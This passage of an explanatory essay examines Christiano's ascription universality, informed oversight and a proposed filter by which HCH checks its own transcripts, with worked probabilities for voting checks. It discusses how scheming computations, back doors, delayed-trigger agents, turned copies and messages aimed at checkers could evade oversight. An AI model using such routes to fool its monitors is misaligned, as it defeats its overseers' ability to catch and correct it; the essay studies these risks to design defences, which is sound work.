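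One system can therefore be universal for one person and not for another. Christiano says that a debate he judges might be universal from his own point of view, while a debate judged by Alice could not be, unless he believed that Alice knew everything he knew. HCH has an advantage here when the observer is also the base human, because every copy starts with all the facts he knew when he was copied, including private ones like the repair to the bridge. A councillor who consults copies of somebody else can't be sure that the copies know everything the councillor knows.

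Christiano accepts that engineers at Google might believe an AI system they had built served its users' interests reasonably well, while users with different beliefs disagreed. He compares this to any other product that well-meaning engineers make, and notes that the engineers can build the AI to defer to users where they disagree. Even then, someone has to judge, based on their own beliefs, whether that deference is working. Christiano considers this dependence on an observer a flaw in his approach, and hopes that a better definition would remove it by specifying directly what makes a belief justified. Philosophers have worked on very similar problems for a long time without making the progress he would need, and he saw no immediate way to start.

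### A larger system for each computation

No fixed system could dominate every computation, because someone could always build a computation with more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore defines a family of systems, A[C], one for each computation C. He calls the family ascription universal, for a given observer and language, if for every C, A[C]'s answers in that language dominate the beliefs that any reasonable procedure ascribes to C.

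Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked whether this meant that A must be better informed than every computation simpler than itself. Christiano's claim is weaker, because it covers C only if C is simple enough compared with A. Max-HCH is a variant of HCH in which each step can use perfect optimisation instead of only a copied human. Christiano hopes, for example, that max-HCH with a budget of kn dominates max-HCH with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than one. He takes as his model the universal Turing machine, a single computer that can run any other computer's program with only a modest slowdown.

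The size of k matters because people might also want to check the system that does the checking. If k were 3, a third layer of checking would take 27 times as much computing power as the original computation, whereas if k were 1.1, it would take only about a third more. Christiano hopes for a k closer to 1.1, so that A[A[C]] is not much larger than A[C].

In the idealised version of universality, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. Christiano sketches one such system, built from two functions that HCH carries out, Info and Answer. Info(a, Q) scores how much advice a would help in answering question Q. The system finds a*, the highest-scoring advice of about the same length as the description of C, and returns Answer(Q, a*). If the description of C took a thousand bits, there would be about 10³⁰¹ possible pieces of advice of that length, too many to try. The idealised version assumes that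 the search succeeds.

Shah uses an example to explain why that assumption helps so much. Three agents have considered whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. One has studied fixed-point theorems, another neural networks, and a third how democratic institutions would respond. A universal system must match what all three have justifiably concluded. If perfect optimisation can pick out the agent with the most important arguments, the system should need only about as much computation as that agent used, rather than as much as all three used together. It would still have to put those arguments into plain English, and Shah was unsure whether that would work when the agent's own knowledge took a very different form.

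In the practical version, A[C] also receives C itself as a hint. For example, it might inspect a transcript of C or, if C is the training of a neural network, have access to the network's internal workings throughout training. Christiano does not expect a practical system to be universal unless its idealised counterpart is. He can therefore ask whether a procedure would be universal with perfect optimisation, and ask separately whether tools for understanding neural networks are good enough to replace that optimisation.

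Under this definition, A must account even for methods that the observer doesn't understand. Christiano gives the example of a computation that searches through simple programs until it finds one that labels a set of training pictures correctly, and then runs that program on a new picture. Even if nobody knows how the program works, its record gives the observer good reason to trust it. If it detects a particular curve that usually appears in pictures of dogs, she should take seriously its implied belief that the new picture contains that curve. A must therefore be able to find out about the curve too. It can use the program's methods because of their record, but it must also uncover whatever else those methods imply about the world.

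### Informed oversight

The main use for universality, and the one Shah found most convincing, is in training AI systems. An overseer scores an agent's actions, and training makes the agent more likely to choose actions that score well. Arbital's *Informed oversight* considers a strong agent that rewards a weaker one. The rewards work if they are an efficient estimate of true value relative to the weaker agent, which roughly means that the weaker agent cannot tell where they are too high or too low. This is difficult to achieve even when the overseer is smarter than the agent.

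To illustrate the problem, Shah's newsletter describes an agent that has to write original literature but copies a passage from a book. The agent knows which book it copied, but the overseer would have to compare the passage with every existing book to find the source. Suppose the passage would be worth 0.9 if it were original but is worth only 0.1 as plagiarism, and the agent's own best effort is worth 0.6 (again, the numbers are invented). An overseer who does not recognise the passage scores it at 0.9, so training rewards the agent for copying. An observer who learned what the agent knew would value the passage at 0.1 but expect the overseer to score it at 0.9, so the overseer's beliefs fail to dominate the agent's.

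If they did dominate, the problem would go away. Let U(a) be the true value of action a, let E₁ be the overseer's expectations, and let E₂ be any beliefs that a reasonable procedure ascribes to the agent. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The overseer rewards each action with its expected value, r(a) = E₁[U(a)].
2. Training has made the agent choose whichever action earns more reward. It chooses a₁ over a₂, so E₁[U(a₁)] > E₁[U(a₂)].
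3. Let Φ be this inequality, together with anything else the observer has learned about the beliefs of the overseer and the agent. Dominance gives E[U(a₁) | Φ] = E[E₁[U(a₁)] | Φ], and the same equation holds for a₂.
4. Subtracting one equation from the other gives E[U(a₁) | Φ] − E[U(a₂) | Φ] = E[E₁[U(a₁)] − E₁[U(a₂)] | Φ], which is greater than zero.

The observer therefore also expects a₁ to be the better action. She does not need to understand the reasons, and she would not change her mind if she learned what the agent believed. In the plagiarism example, the overseer knows about the book because the agent does. The overseer gives the copied passage a score of 0.1, and the agent gets a higher score by writing something of its own.

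Before Christiano defined universality, one suggestion was to let the overseer see how the agent was thinking. The LessWrong version of the Arbital entry *informed oversight* notes that this would let the overseer use all the agent's information, but only if the overseer understood something about how the agent's mind was built. Such access would need to achieve universality. The derivation shows why universality would be enough, but gives no method for achieving it.

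An overseer might instead refuse to reward any action that it did not understand. This would stop the plagiarist only if the overseer realised that it had failed to understand something about the passage. It would also make the agent much less useful, because some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and the agent would have to avoid all of them. However, the overseer only needs to know the facts that the agent has learned, which may be much less work than reconstructing every step of the agent's reasoning.

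The argument covers only choices the agent makes while it still picks the action with the higher reward. Shah imagines an agent that has learned to behave well until someone factors RSA-2048, a particular product of two very large primes. It might earn excellent rewards throughout training and then turn harmful years later. A universal overseer knows what the agent knows now, but the agent may have a disposition to misbehave that nothing has yet triggered and that it doesn't know about. An agent that was already planning to misbehave would be easier to catch, because it would know its plan and so would the overseer.

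### Plans to deceive the system

A computation's hidden goals become dangerous when it acts on them, which usually requires knowledge. Christiano gives the example of a computation C that designs a computer with a back door that an attacker could later use to take control. If the back door is going to work, A[C] will know about it. Another design might exploit a predictable weakness in A's reasoning, such as overlooking certain kinds of consequences. In that case, A[C] will know about the weakness. If A[C] keeps reasoning the same way, Christiano says that it in some sense endorses doing so.

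Let X be 1 if following C's advice leads to disaster, and 0 otherwise. Suppose C is confident its trick will work, so its ascribed belief E₂[X] is 0.95, while A[C] has examined the advice and gives disaster a probability of 0.01. Under dominance, an observer who learns both figures still gives disaster a probability of 0.01. Wei Dai asked whether "we don't expect C to succeed" meant only that success was less likely than not. Christiano said he meant something much stronger. If C is scheming and A cannot tell, he said, the fact that C is scheming should give us no evidence that anything bad is about to happen.

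Most people would find that hard to accept, because they would worry on hearing that a program was 95 per cent confident of deceiving its overseer, however calm the overseer was. For anyone who would worry, A[C] does not dominate C. Universality is therefore a demanding condition that a system has to meet before anyone can rely on it, and nobody can use it to dismiss a suspicion they still have. A good record is not enough either, because a computation might give true answers for years to win people's trust and exploit it later. A system that had noticed only that the answers were true would not dominate the computation, because it would have missed the reason for them.

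C could still trick A by luck, and Christiano accepts that someone with enough knowledge would find it obvious that this will sometimes happen. C might get "epistemically lucky" by relying on an assumption that A considers silly but that turns out to be correct. Suppose C's plan works only if a pressure gauge jams on a particular day. A[C] knows about the plan and rightly regards it as hopeless, and then the gauge jams. Dominance does not rule this out, since it concerns what the observer has reason to expect. Christiano thinks dominance should still be good enough, because people work on AI safety when they have an argument that something bad will happen. A technique that answers the argument deals with the problem that motivated them, though they should keep looking for other reasons to worry.

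A computation might fool A by luck, but luck is a weaker excuse for the failure if someone selected that computation because it fools A. If each of a million computations independently has a one-in-a-million chance of fooling A, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will, and an attacker who could try them all could keep one that worked. Christiano's answer is to apply universality to the entire process, including the selection. C is then the attacker's whole search, and a system that dominates the search knows which attempt succeeded, because the search found that out. But a search through a million computations is far larger than any one of them, and A needs a budget to match. In HCH, memetic selection is itself a search for messages that readers will accept, so checking only the final message would not be enough.

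### Objections to reading beliefs from behaviour

One commenter objected that Christiano was trying to deduce an agent's beliefs from its behaviour. The commenter had previously argued that nobody can generally deduce an agent's preferences this way, even by favouring simple explanations, and thought that beliefs raised the same problem. If a chess program gives away its queen, it may want to win and have misjudged the position, or it may want to lose and have judged the position correctly. To say what the program believes, an observer has to assume something about how rational it is, so in the commenter's view she is "prescribing" its beliefs rather than ascribing them.

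Christiano's definition partly answers this objection, because it doesn't require anyone to identify the correct account. A has to match both the beliefs the program would have if it wanted to win and those it would have if it wanted to lose. But someone still has to decide which accounts are reasonable, and Christiano gives examples instead of a rule, which he calls the biggest source of informality in his definition. Too narrow a range could leave out the only account that would have revealed a malicious pattern's plans, while too wide a range would include accounts like the codebook, which supply knowledge the computation never had and which no system could match.

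Christiano's use of the word "belief" is also open to criticism. He applies it to the answers that A gives, the information behind C's behaviour, and the estimates in his formula, and none of these is quite what people mean by one another's beliefs. One proposed rewriting refers instead to intelligible pieces of information that shape what a computation does. That wording is clearer in some ways, since it avoids the question of whether an image converter has beliefs. But to establish that some piece of information shaped an action, an observer must still work out what the computation would have done without it, which is the hardest part of the definition and the same difficulty that arose with the primality program.

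Shah raises a more practical worry, that a system built to find the most convincing argument might find one that convinces people for the wrong reasons. The definition does not exclude this, because it requires only that the observer trust A[C] over C and over herself. An observer who realised that A[C] might mislead her in this way would not trust it, so A[C] would not meet the definition for her, but if she did not realise this, A[C] could meet the definition and she could still accept a false conclusion. Shah believed, though he was not certain, that Christiano hoped to deal with this partly by restricting what each human reads and partly by having HCH check its own computations for signs of trouble.

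## The filter: HCH checking its own transcripts

Christiano proposed that HCH should inspect its own work for malicious computation and withhold any answer that fails the inspection. Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, describes this check as two functions that call each other. Filtered-HCH answers questions much as HCH does, but submits its work to Filter before returning an answer. Filter uses filtered-HCH to inspect that work.

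### The two functions

In pseudocode, leaving out the budgets of the checks for now, the functions look roughly like this:

```
filtered-HCH(Q, n):
    the base human reads Q and writes subquestions Q₁ ... Qₘ, or none
    for each subquestion Qᵢ:
        Aᵢ ← filtered-HCH(Qᵢ, nᵢ)
    the base human reads A₁ ... Aₘ and writes an answer A
    τ ← the transcript of this computation
    if Filter(τ) = "problem": return ⟂
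    otherwise: return A

Filter(τ):
    repeat three times:
        a ← the best argument that τ is problematic,
            as scored by filtered-HCH                        (Info)
        v ← filtered-HCH("In light of a, is τ problematic?") (Trouble)
    if at least two of the three verdicts v are "yes": return "problem"
    otherwise: return "no problem"
```

When Filter finds something wrong, whoever asked the question gets the symbol ⟂ instead of an answer. Maggie Hayes's *Universality and the “Filter”* (2021) calls the two steps of the check Info and Trouble. Info searches for the most useful way to find out whether HCH's results are problematic, and Trouble uses that method to check whether they are.

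Dividing the check like this makes the final judgement easier. A person asked whether anything is wrong in a record of a thousand exchanges would hardly know where to start. If told that a figure in the 400th answer has no source, the same person can look it up and decide whether it matters. Info is the hard part, because the check works only if the search finds the best criticism, which may be one of an enormous number of possible ones.

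Suppose the town council puts its question about the bridge to filtered-HCH. The third subquestion, about the people who cross the bridge, goes to a copy who asks two more copies about ordinary drivers and about ambulances. The trouble starts with the copy who receives the ambulance question:

1. He writes, "The dam upstream is unsafe. The council must hear this at once." Filter inspects his transcript, which consists of one question and one answer. The best argument against it is that he ignored his question. Two of the three checks decide that a man may do this in an emergency, so the answer passes.
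2. The copy above him drops his own question and writes, "A colleague has found that the dam upstream is unsafe. Tell the council before anything else."
3. Filter inspects this copy's transcript, which includes the exchanges below him. Info now finds a better argument: the record contains no evidence about the dam, and the second man has turned a claim into a finding.
4. Trouble compares this argument with the record. Two of the three checks say that it shows a problem.
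5. Filtered-HCH returns ⟂. The man at the top receives two ordinary answers and a ⟂ where the warning would have been. He can ask about drivers and ambulances again, or ask what evidence there is about the dam.

Without the filter, the man at the top would have seen only the second man's sentence, which sounds like the result of an inspection. The transcript shows where the sentence came from. It could also show that forty people repeated a claim that originated with only one of them, which none of them could have known.

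### Reading the transcript as untrusted input

Shah notes that the people in the HCH tree treat the transcript as a trusted computation, while the checkers in Filter treat it as untrusted input. When the man at the top reads that the bridge will stay safe for about four years, he relies on that figure as he would on his own arithmetic. A checker should treat the figure as evidence about how somebody came to write it, asking which subanswers it depends on and what a reader who believed it would do next.

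A malicious message can be aimed at the checker. It might contain a claim that an earlier inspection cleared it, or that people will die if it is withheld. Programmers face a similar problem when a website passes text typed by a visitor to a database, which should store the text and never run it as a command. The database can keep text completely separate from commands, but a person can't protect himself this way because he has to understand a text before he can judge it, and understanding it may be enough to change his mind.

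Distrust therefore works best against messages that rely on the reader's trust, such as a false claim of authority. It helps much less against something like the frightening proof, which works without that trust.

### Why the filter should know what the computation knows

The case for the filter rests on the idea that a computation capable of breaking HCH must contain the knowledge of how to do it. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

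1. **Premise:** A malicious computation C is running on top of the people in the tree, and its attempt to break HCH would work for a reason, rather than by luck.
2. **Premise:** C "knows" that reason, meaning that some reasonable ascription procedure would credit C with it.
3. **Premise:** Filtered-HCH is universal with respect to any computation that a smaller version of HCH could host, so it knows the reason as well.
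4. **Premise:** The copies who run the check regard such an attempt as a problem, and say so.
5. **Conclusion:** Filter reports a problem, and filtered-HCH withholds the answer.

A message can work for a reason that no one in the tree knows. A catchy tune, for example, spreads because of how human memory works, even though it contains no theory of memory. Hubinger raised a related difficulty in *Nuances with ascription universality*. Suppose an AI system searches for ways to betray its users, and training then compresses the results into something like a lookup table, listing a response to each situation. Few people would ascribe beliefs to the table, yet its responses could still betray the users. Christiano replied that such a table is easy to dominate, because any malicious thinking behind its design does not count as the table's own. Dominating the table is then not enough to make it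 safe, and Shah concluded that the overseer must be universal with respect to the whole training process.

In HCH, the transcript plays the role of the training process. If a warning became persuasive because people in the tree repeated some versions and dropped others, the transcript records every choice they made, and a checker that knew everything in it could work out what the surviving versions had in common. But an attacker outside the tree might use a powerful AI system to test a million questions on a model of the base human, then submit the one that makes a copy of the human work against its task. The transcript would contain that question but none of the attacker's research. Christiano's remedy in *Towards formalizing universality* is to cover the whole search. Here, that would require a filter that could match the attacker's research without seeing it.

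There is some reason to expect a checker to keep up with an attacker inside the tree. Suppose a turned copy drafts a hundred versions of his answer and sends the one he thinks will most influence the man above him. A checker with the same abilities can predict that influence just as well. If the copy asked other people to help with the drafts, the transcript includes their work. If he wrote them all in his head, the checker sees only the version he sent and can't tell whether he chose it for its effect or simply wrote well. One such answer might pass, but a long series would be easier to spot, since the errors would all push the reader in the same direction.

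Checking becomes harder when nobody in the tree knows how to settle the question. A turned copy might argue for some view about what the town owes to future generations, and choose his argument only because it persuades people. The checker can know that it will persuade the man above, but a good argument would persuade him too. According to Christiano's argument, the checker will know what the turned copy knows, but the turned copy may not know whether his own argument is sound.

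The fourth premise fails outright when the base human approves of the deception. If he would exaggerate the danger of the bridge to stop the vote on the chemical plant, the copies in Filter will probably agree that he should. They will know what the answer is meant to do and see no problem with it. The filter can help against a goal that the base human rejects, but it doesn't help a council that is worried about his own goals.

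### A system that depends on its own honesty

Filter is reliable only if filtered-HCH gives it honest verdicts, and filtered-HCH is reliable only if Filter works. The definitions allow a malicious computation to take over all the checks, so that each approves the others.

cousin_it's brainwashing copies exposed a similar weakness in HCH, which a shrinking budget cured. The filter, however, needs its budget to grow. If an answer costs n, a check that dominates it costs kn, a check on that check costs k²n, and the series has no natural end. Designers would have to stop it somewhere and leave the last layer of checks unchecked. Repeating every check three times adds to the expense. Even if k were 1.1, which is about as low as Christiano hopes for, each layer would cost 3.3 times as much as the one before, and the fifth would cost about 390 times as much as the original answer. Those figures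 leave out Info's search.

The growing budget also makes safety harder to prove. A proof that a recursive system is safe would normally start with the smallest trees and use the safety of each size to establish the safety of the next. With the filter, an answer of size n is trustworthy only if a check of size kn is trustworthy, so the proof would need to establish the larger case first.

This gap closes if we assume that filtered-HCH is universal, but that assumption already contains much of the conclusion. If a malicious computation had taken over filtered-HCH, filtered-HCH would answer "no problem". Christiano determines its beliefs from its answers, so it would count as believing that there was no problem, and it would fail to dominate the computation that had taken it over. Showing that filtered-HCH is universal therefore requires showing, among other things, that nothing has taken it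 over.

The argument still connects two problems that might have needed separate solutions. An overseer that trains an AI system needs to know what that system knows, and HCH needs to know what is happening inside its own tree. In his reply to Hubinger, Christiano said he expected the right definition of universality to work for both. Someone who established universality directly, perhaps from facts about how people reason in small groups, could then apply that result to the filter without further work.

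### The arithmetic of random failures

The filter is easiest to analyse under Shah's easier threat model, in which a computation with budget n fails at random with chance ε. A check with budget kn has about k times as many opportunities to go wrong, so it fails with a chance of about kε. Filter reaches the wrong verdict only if at least two of its three checks fail. If they fail independently, the chance of this is

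3(kε)²(1 − kε) + (kε)³ ≈ 3(kε)².

The 3 is there because three different pairs of checks could fail together. Shah's summary leaves it out and gives k²ε², which he compares with the original ε. The result is much smaller than ε if k²ε is much smaller than one, and the missing 3 matters only near the borderline. If ε is one in a million, the figures are:

| Cost of a check, k | Chance that one check fails | Chance that at least two of three fail | Compared with ε |
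|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 3,300 times smaller |
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | about 33 times smaller |
| 577 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | the same |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | three times larger |

Hayes writes that a sanity check works only if the checker is more reliable than the system it checks. The filter as a whole has to meet this condition, but its individual checks don't. When k is 100, each check is a hundred times less reliable than the original computation, yet a vote among three of them is about 33 times more reliable. When k is 1,000, the vote is less reliable than the computation it checks.

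That last row suggests that an expensive filter would be worse than no filter, but this depends on what a failed check can do. If Filter can only pass an answer or withhold it, a failed check cannot turn a good answer into a bad one. For the council to receive a malicious answer, the original computation has to fail as well. If its failure is independent of the checks, the chance of all this happening together is

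ε × 3(kε)² = 3k²ε³,

or 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ when k is 100 and 3 × 10⁻¹² when k is 1,000. By this measure, both filters are an enormous improvement.

Shah does not explain why his figure lacks the extra ε. He describes it as the chance of a malicious computation getting through, which could mean the chance that Filter passes an answer that is already malicious. If so, it is not directly comparable with ε, the chance that the answer becomes malicious. His figure also works as a cautious upper limit. A bad answer passes only if at least two checks fail, so if the checks fail independently of one another, the chance of its passing is at most 3(kε)², however their failures relate to the original failure.

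A filter that can only withhold answers may still do harm. Suppose the man at the top asks his question again whenever he receives ⟂. A malicious filter could then reject honest answers until one suited its purpose. If it rejected 99 answers and passed the hundredth, the council would read an honest answer, but the filter would have chosen which one. For anyone who worries about this, a failure of the checks is a failure in itself, and the last row of the table describes a filter that is worse than none.

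### When the checks fail together

Majority voting suits the filter because "Is there a problem?" has only two possible answers, so two honest checkers who both see the problem will always outvote a malicious one. Christiano's earlier scheme also used voting to make an unreliable system more reliable, but its honest voters had to agree on one of many possible answers. Shah considers the filter's version significantly better for this reason.

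The formula assumes that honest checkers always see the problem. If each of them misses a subtle problem one time in ten, at least two of the three will miss it about 3 per cent of the time, even if none of the checks is malicious. That is about a million times more often than the 3 × 10⁻⁸ in the table. If checkers miss a kind of problem more often than not, voting makes the result worse. When each of three checkers misses it 60 per cent of the time, the majority will miss it about 65 per cent of the time. Universality is supposed to rule out such misses, so the arithmetic depends on the same assumption as the rest of the argument.

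The three checks must also fail for different reasons. Perfect copies would all give the same verdict, so asking three is no better than asking one, and when k is 100 the chance of a wrong verdict would be one in ten thousand. Designers could give each copy a different starting point, or show each one the transcript in a different order, but the copies would still share the same blind spots.

Even a small overlap in the causes of failure removes most of the benefit of using three checks. Suppose that 1 per cent of a check's failures have a cause that affects all three checks, and the rest are independent. With k at 100, the chance that a shared cause produces a wrong verdict is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or one in a million. This equals the original ε and is about 33 times the chance of a wrong verdict with fully independent checks.

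A version of HCH built from AI models would probably have a good deal of overlap. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that AI agents doing alignment research share weights, training processes and data sources, which makes their work more correlated than human research. The filter would have a similar problem if one trained model played both the people in the tree and the people who check them. Mistakes would also be harder to correct afterwards than in most fields. The same paper argues that later research or real-world behaviour often exposes an error that one experiment missed, but that alignment lacks safe feedback loops of this kind.

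### Inputs that always cause failure

Overlap is complete under Shah's harder threat model, in which particular inputs make failure very likely. If a text causes nine in ten copies who read it to fail, and each check has to read it, a vote among three checks will probably be wrong, and one among three hundred almost certainly will be.

Christiano needed a different argument for these cases. As Shah understands it, the malicious computation runs on top of aligned people, so only a small part of the whole can be malicious. A small instance of filtered-HCH might be able to detect that part, and might be too small to run the malicious computation. Shah was not confident in this reading, and singled out this part of the post as the one he particularly did not understand.

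If a malicious program carried out by hand needs ten thousand people, no group of a thousand can run it. A group of a thousand could still read some of the messages that the ten thousand exchanged, and might find the place where the program compares different ways of wording a warning. If small groups could do this reliably, they would also solve the problem of the growing budget, because small trees would check larger ones, and the proof could start with the smallest and work upwards.

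But the argument from universality requires the checker to be larger than the computation it checks, because the checker needs a budget of kn to know everything that a computation of size n knows. Any checker large enough to understand the malicious computation therefore also seems large enough to host it.

A checker might be able to understand a computation without being large enough to host it, because running a computation on top of people may be wasteful. The following figures are invented, and the calculation does not come from Christiano or Shah. Suppose that one person who wanted to deceive the council could work out the plan in 100 hours, but that people carrying it out unknowingly, through messages that each look innocent, would need 10,000 hours. If k is 10, a checker needs 1,000 hours to know everything the plan involves, which is only a tenth of the time the plan needs to run.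 If carrying it out unknowingly took only 500 hours, the same checker could host it. The small-instance argument works when understanding a computation takes less time than hosting it, and it is unclear how often that is true.

The filter looks most promising for programs that people execute one trivial step at a time, because that is an extremely slow way to compute anything. It looks least promising for a copy of the human who has changed sides. He thinks at full speed and knows what he is doing, so running on a human doesn't put his plan at a disadvantage. If one short text is enough to make him change sides, the same text can do this to a checker who works alone, which is the smallest possible instance of HCH.

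A small checker would also have to find the malicious part. The ten-level tree contains 1.1 billion exchanges, so checking them in batches of a thousand would take about 1.1 million checkers. A computation spread over many batches might look harmless in each one, as a few steps of the chess program would.

### Hayes's parable, and the case for simple caution

Hayes explains the filter with a parable. An HCH team has spent a decade improving social welfare, as measured by its own metrics. It then proposes turning everybody's skin blue, because this scores higher on the metrics than anything it has suggested before. A board of humans assumes that the team wants to end inequality based on skin colour and approves the plan. The treatment harms some people's health and ends customs that mattered to them, and a third of the world has turned blue before anyone stops it.

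In a second version of the story, Info and Trouble examine the proposal. Info looks beyond the team's metrics to health records and to literature, where people often describe changes to their bodies with dread. Trouble judges that these findings show a serious problem, and the team stops at its fourth patient.

The parable makes a good case for judging a plan by standards other than those that produced it, but it illustrates a different danger from the one in Christiano's argument. The welfare team is sincere and does not know that blue skin will make people miserable. A filter that knew everything the team knew would learn only that the metrics looked excellent. To catch the mistake, it would have to know things the team had never considered. The claim that a computation knows why its attack will work does not help when the computation isn't attacking anyone.

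One reader asked how this improved on telling the human overseers, "no, really, be conservative about implementing things that might go wrong". The reader also asked why the design had two parts and whether it would take a lot of resources. Hayes answered that the overseers could follow that advice by building a filter, and that a separate risk analysis would help control the quality of the system's work. She accepted that the design might take a lot of resources, and hoped that better information about risks would make the system safer.

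Hayes's first point is reasonable. The board in the parable was cautious enough to hold a long meeting, but it ended the meeting with no better information than it had at the start. Caution alone could have led it to reject everything unusual, including the team's best ideas. But her answer does not show that a filter would supply the missing information. Hayes compares the filter to the agencies that test new drugs, which became stricter after thalidomide, a treatment for nausea in pregnancy, caused babies to be born without arms and legs. Those agencies require trials on patients, whereas the filter has only a transcript and whatever its members already know. Hayes herself writes of the filter that "I would barely say it exists", and she leaves open what should count as a useful method or a problematic result.

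### The cost of withheld answers

A filter that returned ⟂ every time would never let a malicious answer through, so a filter's usefulness also depends on how often it passes good ones. Info makes false alarms likely because it searches for the strongest case against a transcript, and nobody searches for the case in its favour. If one argument in a million would wrongly convince a careful reader, a search through a billion arguments will find about a thousand of them. Nearly every plan also has some genuine fault, so Trouble has to decide whether the fault is serious enough to withhold the whole answer, which is a much vaguer question than whether the fault exists.

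Suppose each check wrongly objects to one good answer in a hundred, and the checks err independently. A majority of three will then reject about three good answers in ten thousand. The bridge tree has ten answers, so the chance of losing one is 0.3 per cent. In the ten-level tree, filtered-HCH would withhold about 330,000 good answers.

The effect of ⟂ on the tree depends on how people respond to it. If everyone who received a ⟂ had to return ⟂ too, the ten-level tree would almost never answer a question. For it to have even a one-in-two chance of answering, each check would have to raise a false alarm less than once in about 70,000 inspections. The tree would cope much better if people could reword the question or carry on without the missing answer. Someone who receives nine good answers and one ⟂ can often still do the job. But repeated attempts also give a malicious message more chances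 to pass, and an attacker needs only one success. If a bad answer has a 3 per cent chance of passing on each of ten independent attempts, it has about a 26 per cent chance of passing at least once.

A turned copy could also use the filter to suppress honest evidence. Suppose his branch is about to report that the bridge is safe, and he wants the council to think otherwise. He can add something so suspicious that Filter rejects the whole branch. The man above him would see only ⟂, and would have to choose between repair and replacement without that evidence.

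Returning ⟂ is safe only if waiting does the council no serious harm. If the dam in the example really is about to fail, the copy who raised the alarm was right to abandon his question, and the filter should not have stopped him. Making Trouble more tolerant of emergencies would let that warning through, but a malicious message disguised as an emergency warning could then pass more easily too.

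## Limiting what each human sees, and voting over answers

The filter inspects an answer after someone in the tree has written it. Christiano also wanted fewer people in the tree to behave badly in the first place. In *Towards formalizing universality* he says he does not expect HCH to be universal if the human at each node has to respond to every possible input, because arbitrarily complex inputs are likely to make that human behave badly. He would restrict each person to a set of inputs small enough that the person behaves reasonably on all of them, but rich enough for the tree to remain universal.

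His work contains three methods that could help:

| Method | What goes in | What happens | What comes out | Threat it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability amplification | Several copies, each of whom occasionally fails | They propose answers and vote | A group that fails less often | Random failures, whatever the input |
| Security amplification | Copies whom certain inputs can turn against their task | A group splits each question into simpler ones | A group that is harder to attack | Inputs that nearly always cause failure |
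| Meta-execution | A message that may be unsafe to read whole | Copies handle its parts separately | An answer written without anyone reading the whole message | The same dangerous inputs |

Meta-execution is the procedure Christiano proposed for achieving security amplification. Shah's two threat models, in the Alignment Newsletter, correspond to the first two rows.

### Voting among copies

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Reliability amplification would combine several copies of him into a group that wanted this on only one day in a billion. He thinks this is probably possible, because a group of mostly trustworthy copies is very unlikely to contain two bad ones.

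His voting scheme takes three copies at random and lets them talk. Each proposes an answer, then votes for all the proposals he approves of. The group picks at random from those with the most votes. If each copy has a small chance ε of being bad, the chance that two or more are bad is about 3ε², which is small enough to ignore. The chance that exactly one is bad is about 3ε. If the two honest copies could not tell good proposals from bad ones, the bad proposal would win a third of the time, and the group would fail with a chance of 3ε × ⅓ = ε, the same as a single copy without a vote. Voting therefore helps only if honest copies are better than chance at recognising a good answer.

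The copies don't need this skill for a yes-or-no question, like the one used in the filter. Christiano contrasts this with an open question that has 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks an answer at random. Three copies will nearly always give three different answers. If the copies with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, no vote can bring the failure rate below one in a hundred.

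The council's question about its bridge is open in this sense. One copy might recommend a new bridge next spring, another a repair in two years and a third a ferry, and all three plans might be sensible. The group could vote on whether each plan would do serious harm, but if it voted no on all three, the council still would not know which was best. A bad copy could also cast the deciding vote between two honest proposals, choosing whichever had a flaw the others had missed. Christiano thinks honest copies can resist this if the bad copy is no cleverer than they are, which should be true when all of them are copies of the same man.

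Plans with several steps are harder to vote on. Each copy may propose a first step that makes sense only as part of a plan only he knows. Once the group has chosen a step, it depends on the copy who proposed it for the rest, and the others can't take over if he fails. To avoid this, the copies would have to agree on a written plan that any of them could continue. Writing that plan and criticising one another's proposals would leave each copy less time to think about the question.

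Voting also has to make up for the risk that comes from dividing up the work. Suppose ten people work on a question, and one failure is enough to spoil the result. The table shows what happens if three such teams answer a yes-or-no question and the majority wins, assuming that all failures are independent:

| Chance that one person fails | Chance that a team of ten fails | Chance that most of three teams fail |
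|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.03% |

In the first row, the group is less reliable than one person, even with the vote. In the second, it is about three times more reliable. The break-even point is roughly one failure in 300, so building a reliable tree requires people who are already fairly reliable.

### Making attacks harder to find

Christiano uses "attack" to mean a sequence of messages that makes someone stop cooperating with the person he is talking to. Voting is no defence against an attack that works on every copy. Security amplification would combine copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. The argument that this is possible goes as follows:

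1. Suppose that questions can be ranked by complexity, and that a group can split any question above some low level k⁰ into simpler ones.
2. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. Suppose that kᴬ is greater than k⁰, so that the questions too simple to split are all safe.
3. When a question complex enough to contain an attack arrives, the group splits it until every piece is below kᴬ. Nobody reads anything that could turn him.
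4. The simplest attack on the group must therefore be more complex than the simplest attack on one person. A group made up of such groups is harder still to attack.

The gains could compound quickly. If each round made attacks ten times harder to find, an attacker who needed 10⁸ attempts at the start would need 10³⁰ after twenty-two rounds.

Christiano measures complexity by how hard it would be to come up with a question by chance. He imagines a random process that sometimes types meaningless characters and sometimes asks about events in his life. Half the time, it makes up a question and then picks one of the subquestions that would come up in answering it. If the process produces Q with probability µ(Q), the complexity of Q is

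k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in a billion attempts has a complexity of about 30 bits.

A subquestion is simple, by this measure, if many different questions lead to it. "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. If questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on each have N subquestions, and Q′ is among them every time, then µ(Q′) is at least

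(µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

The formula includes a factor of 2 because the process picks a subquestion only half the time. Suppose N is 16 and 3,200 equally likely questions lead to Q′. Then Q′ is at least a hundred times as likely as any one of them, which makes it at least 6.6 bits simpler. If only one question leads to Q′, the formula does not show that Q′ is simpler. Splitting a question therefore helps only if each piece reveals little about the question it came from. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition of complexity, and he expected someone to find a better one.

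### How little a person may read

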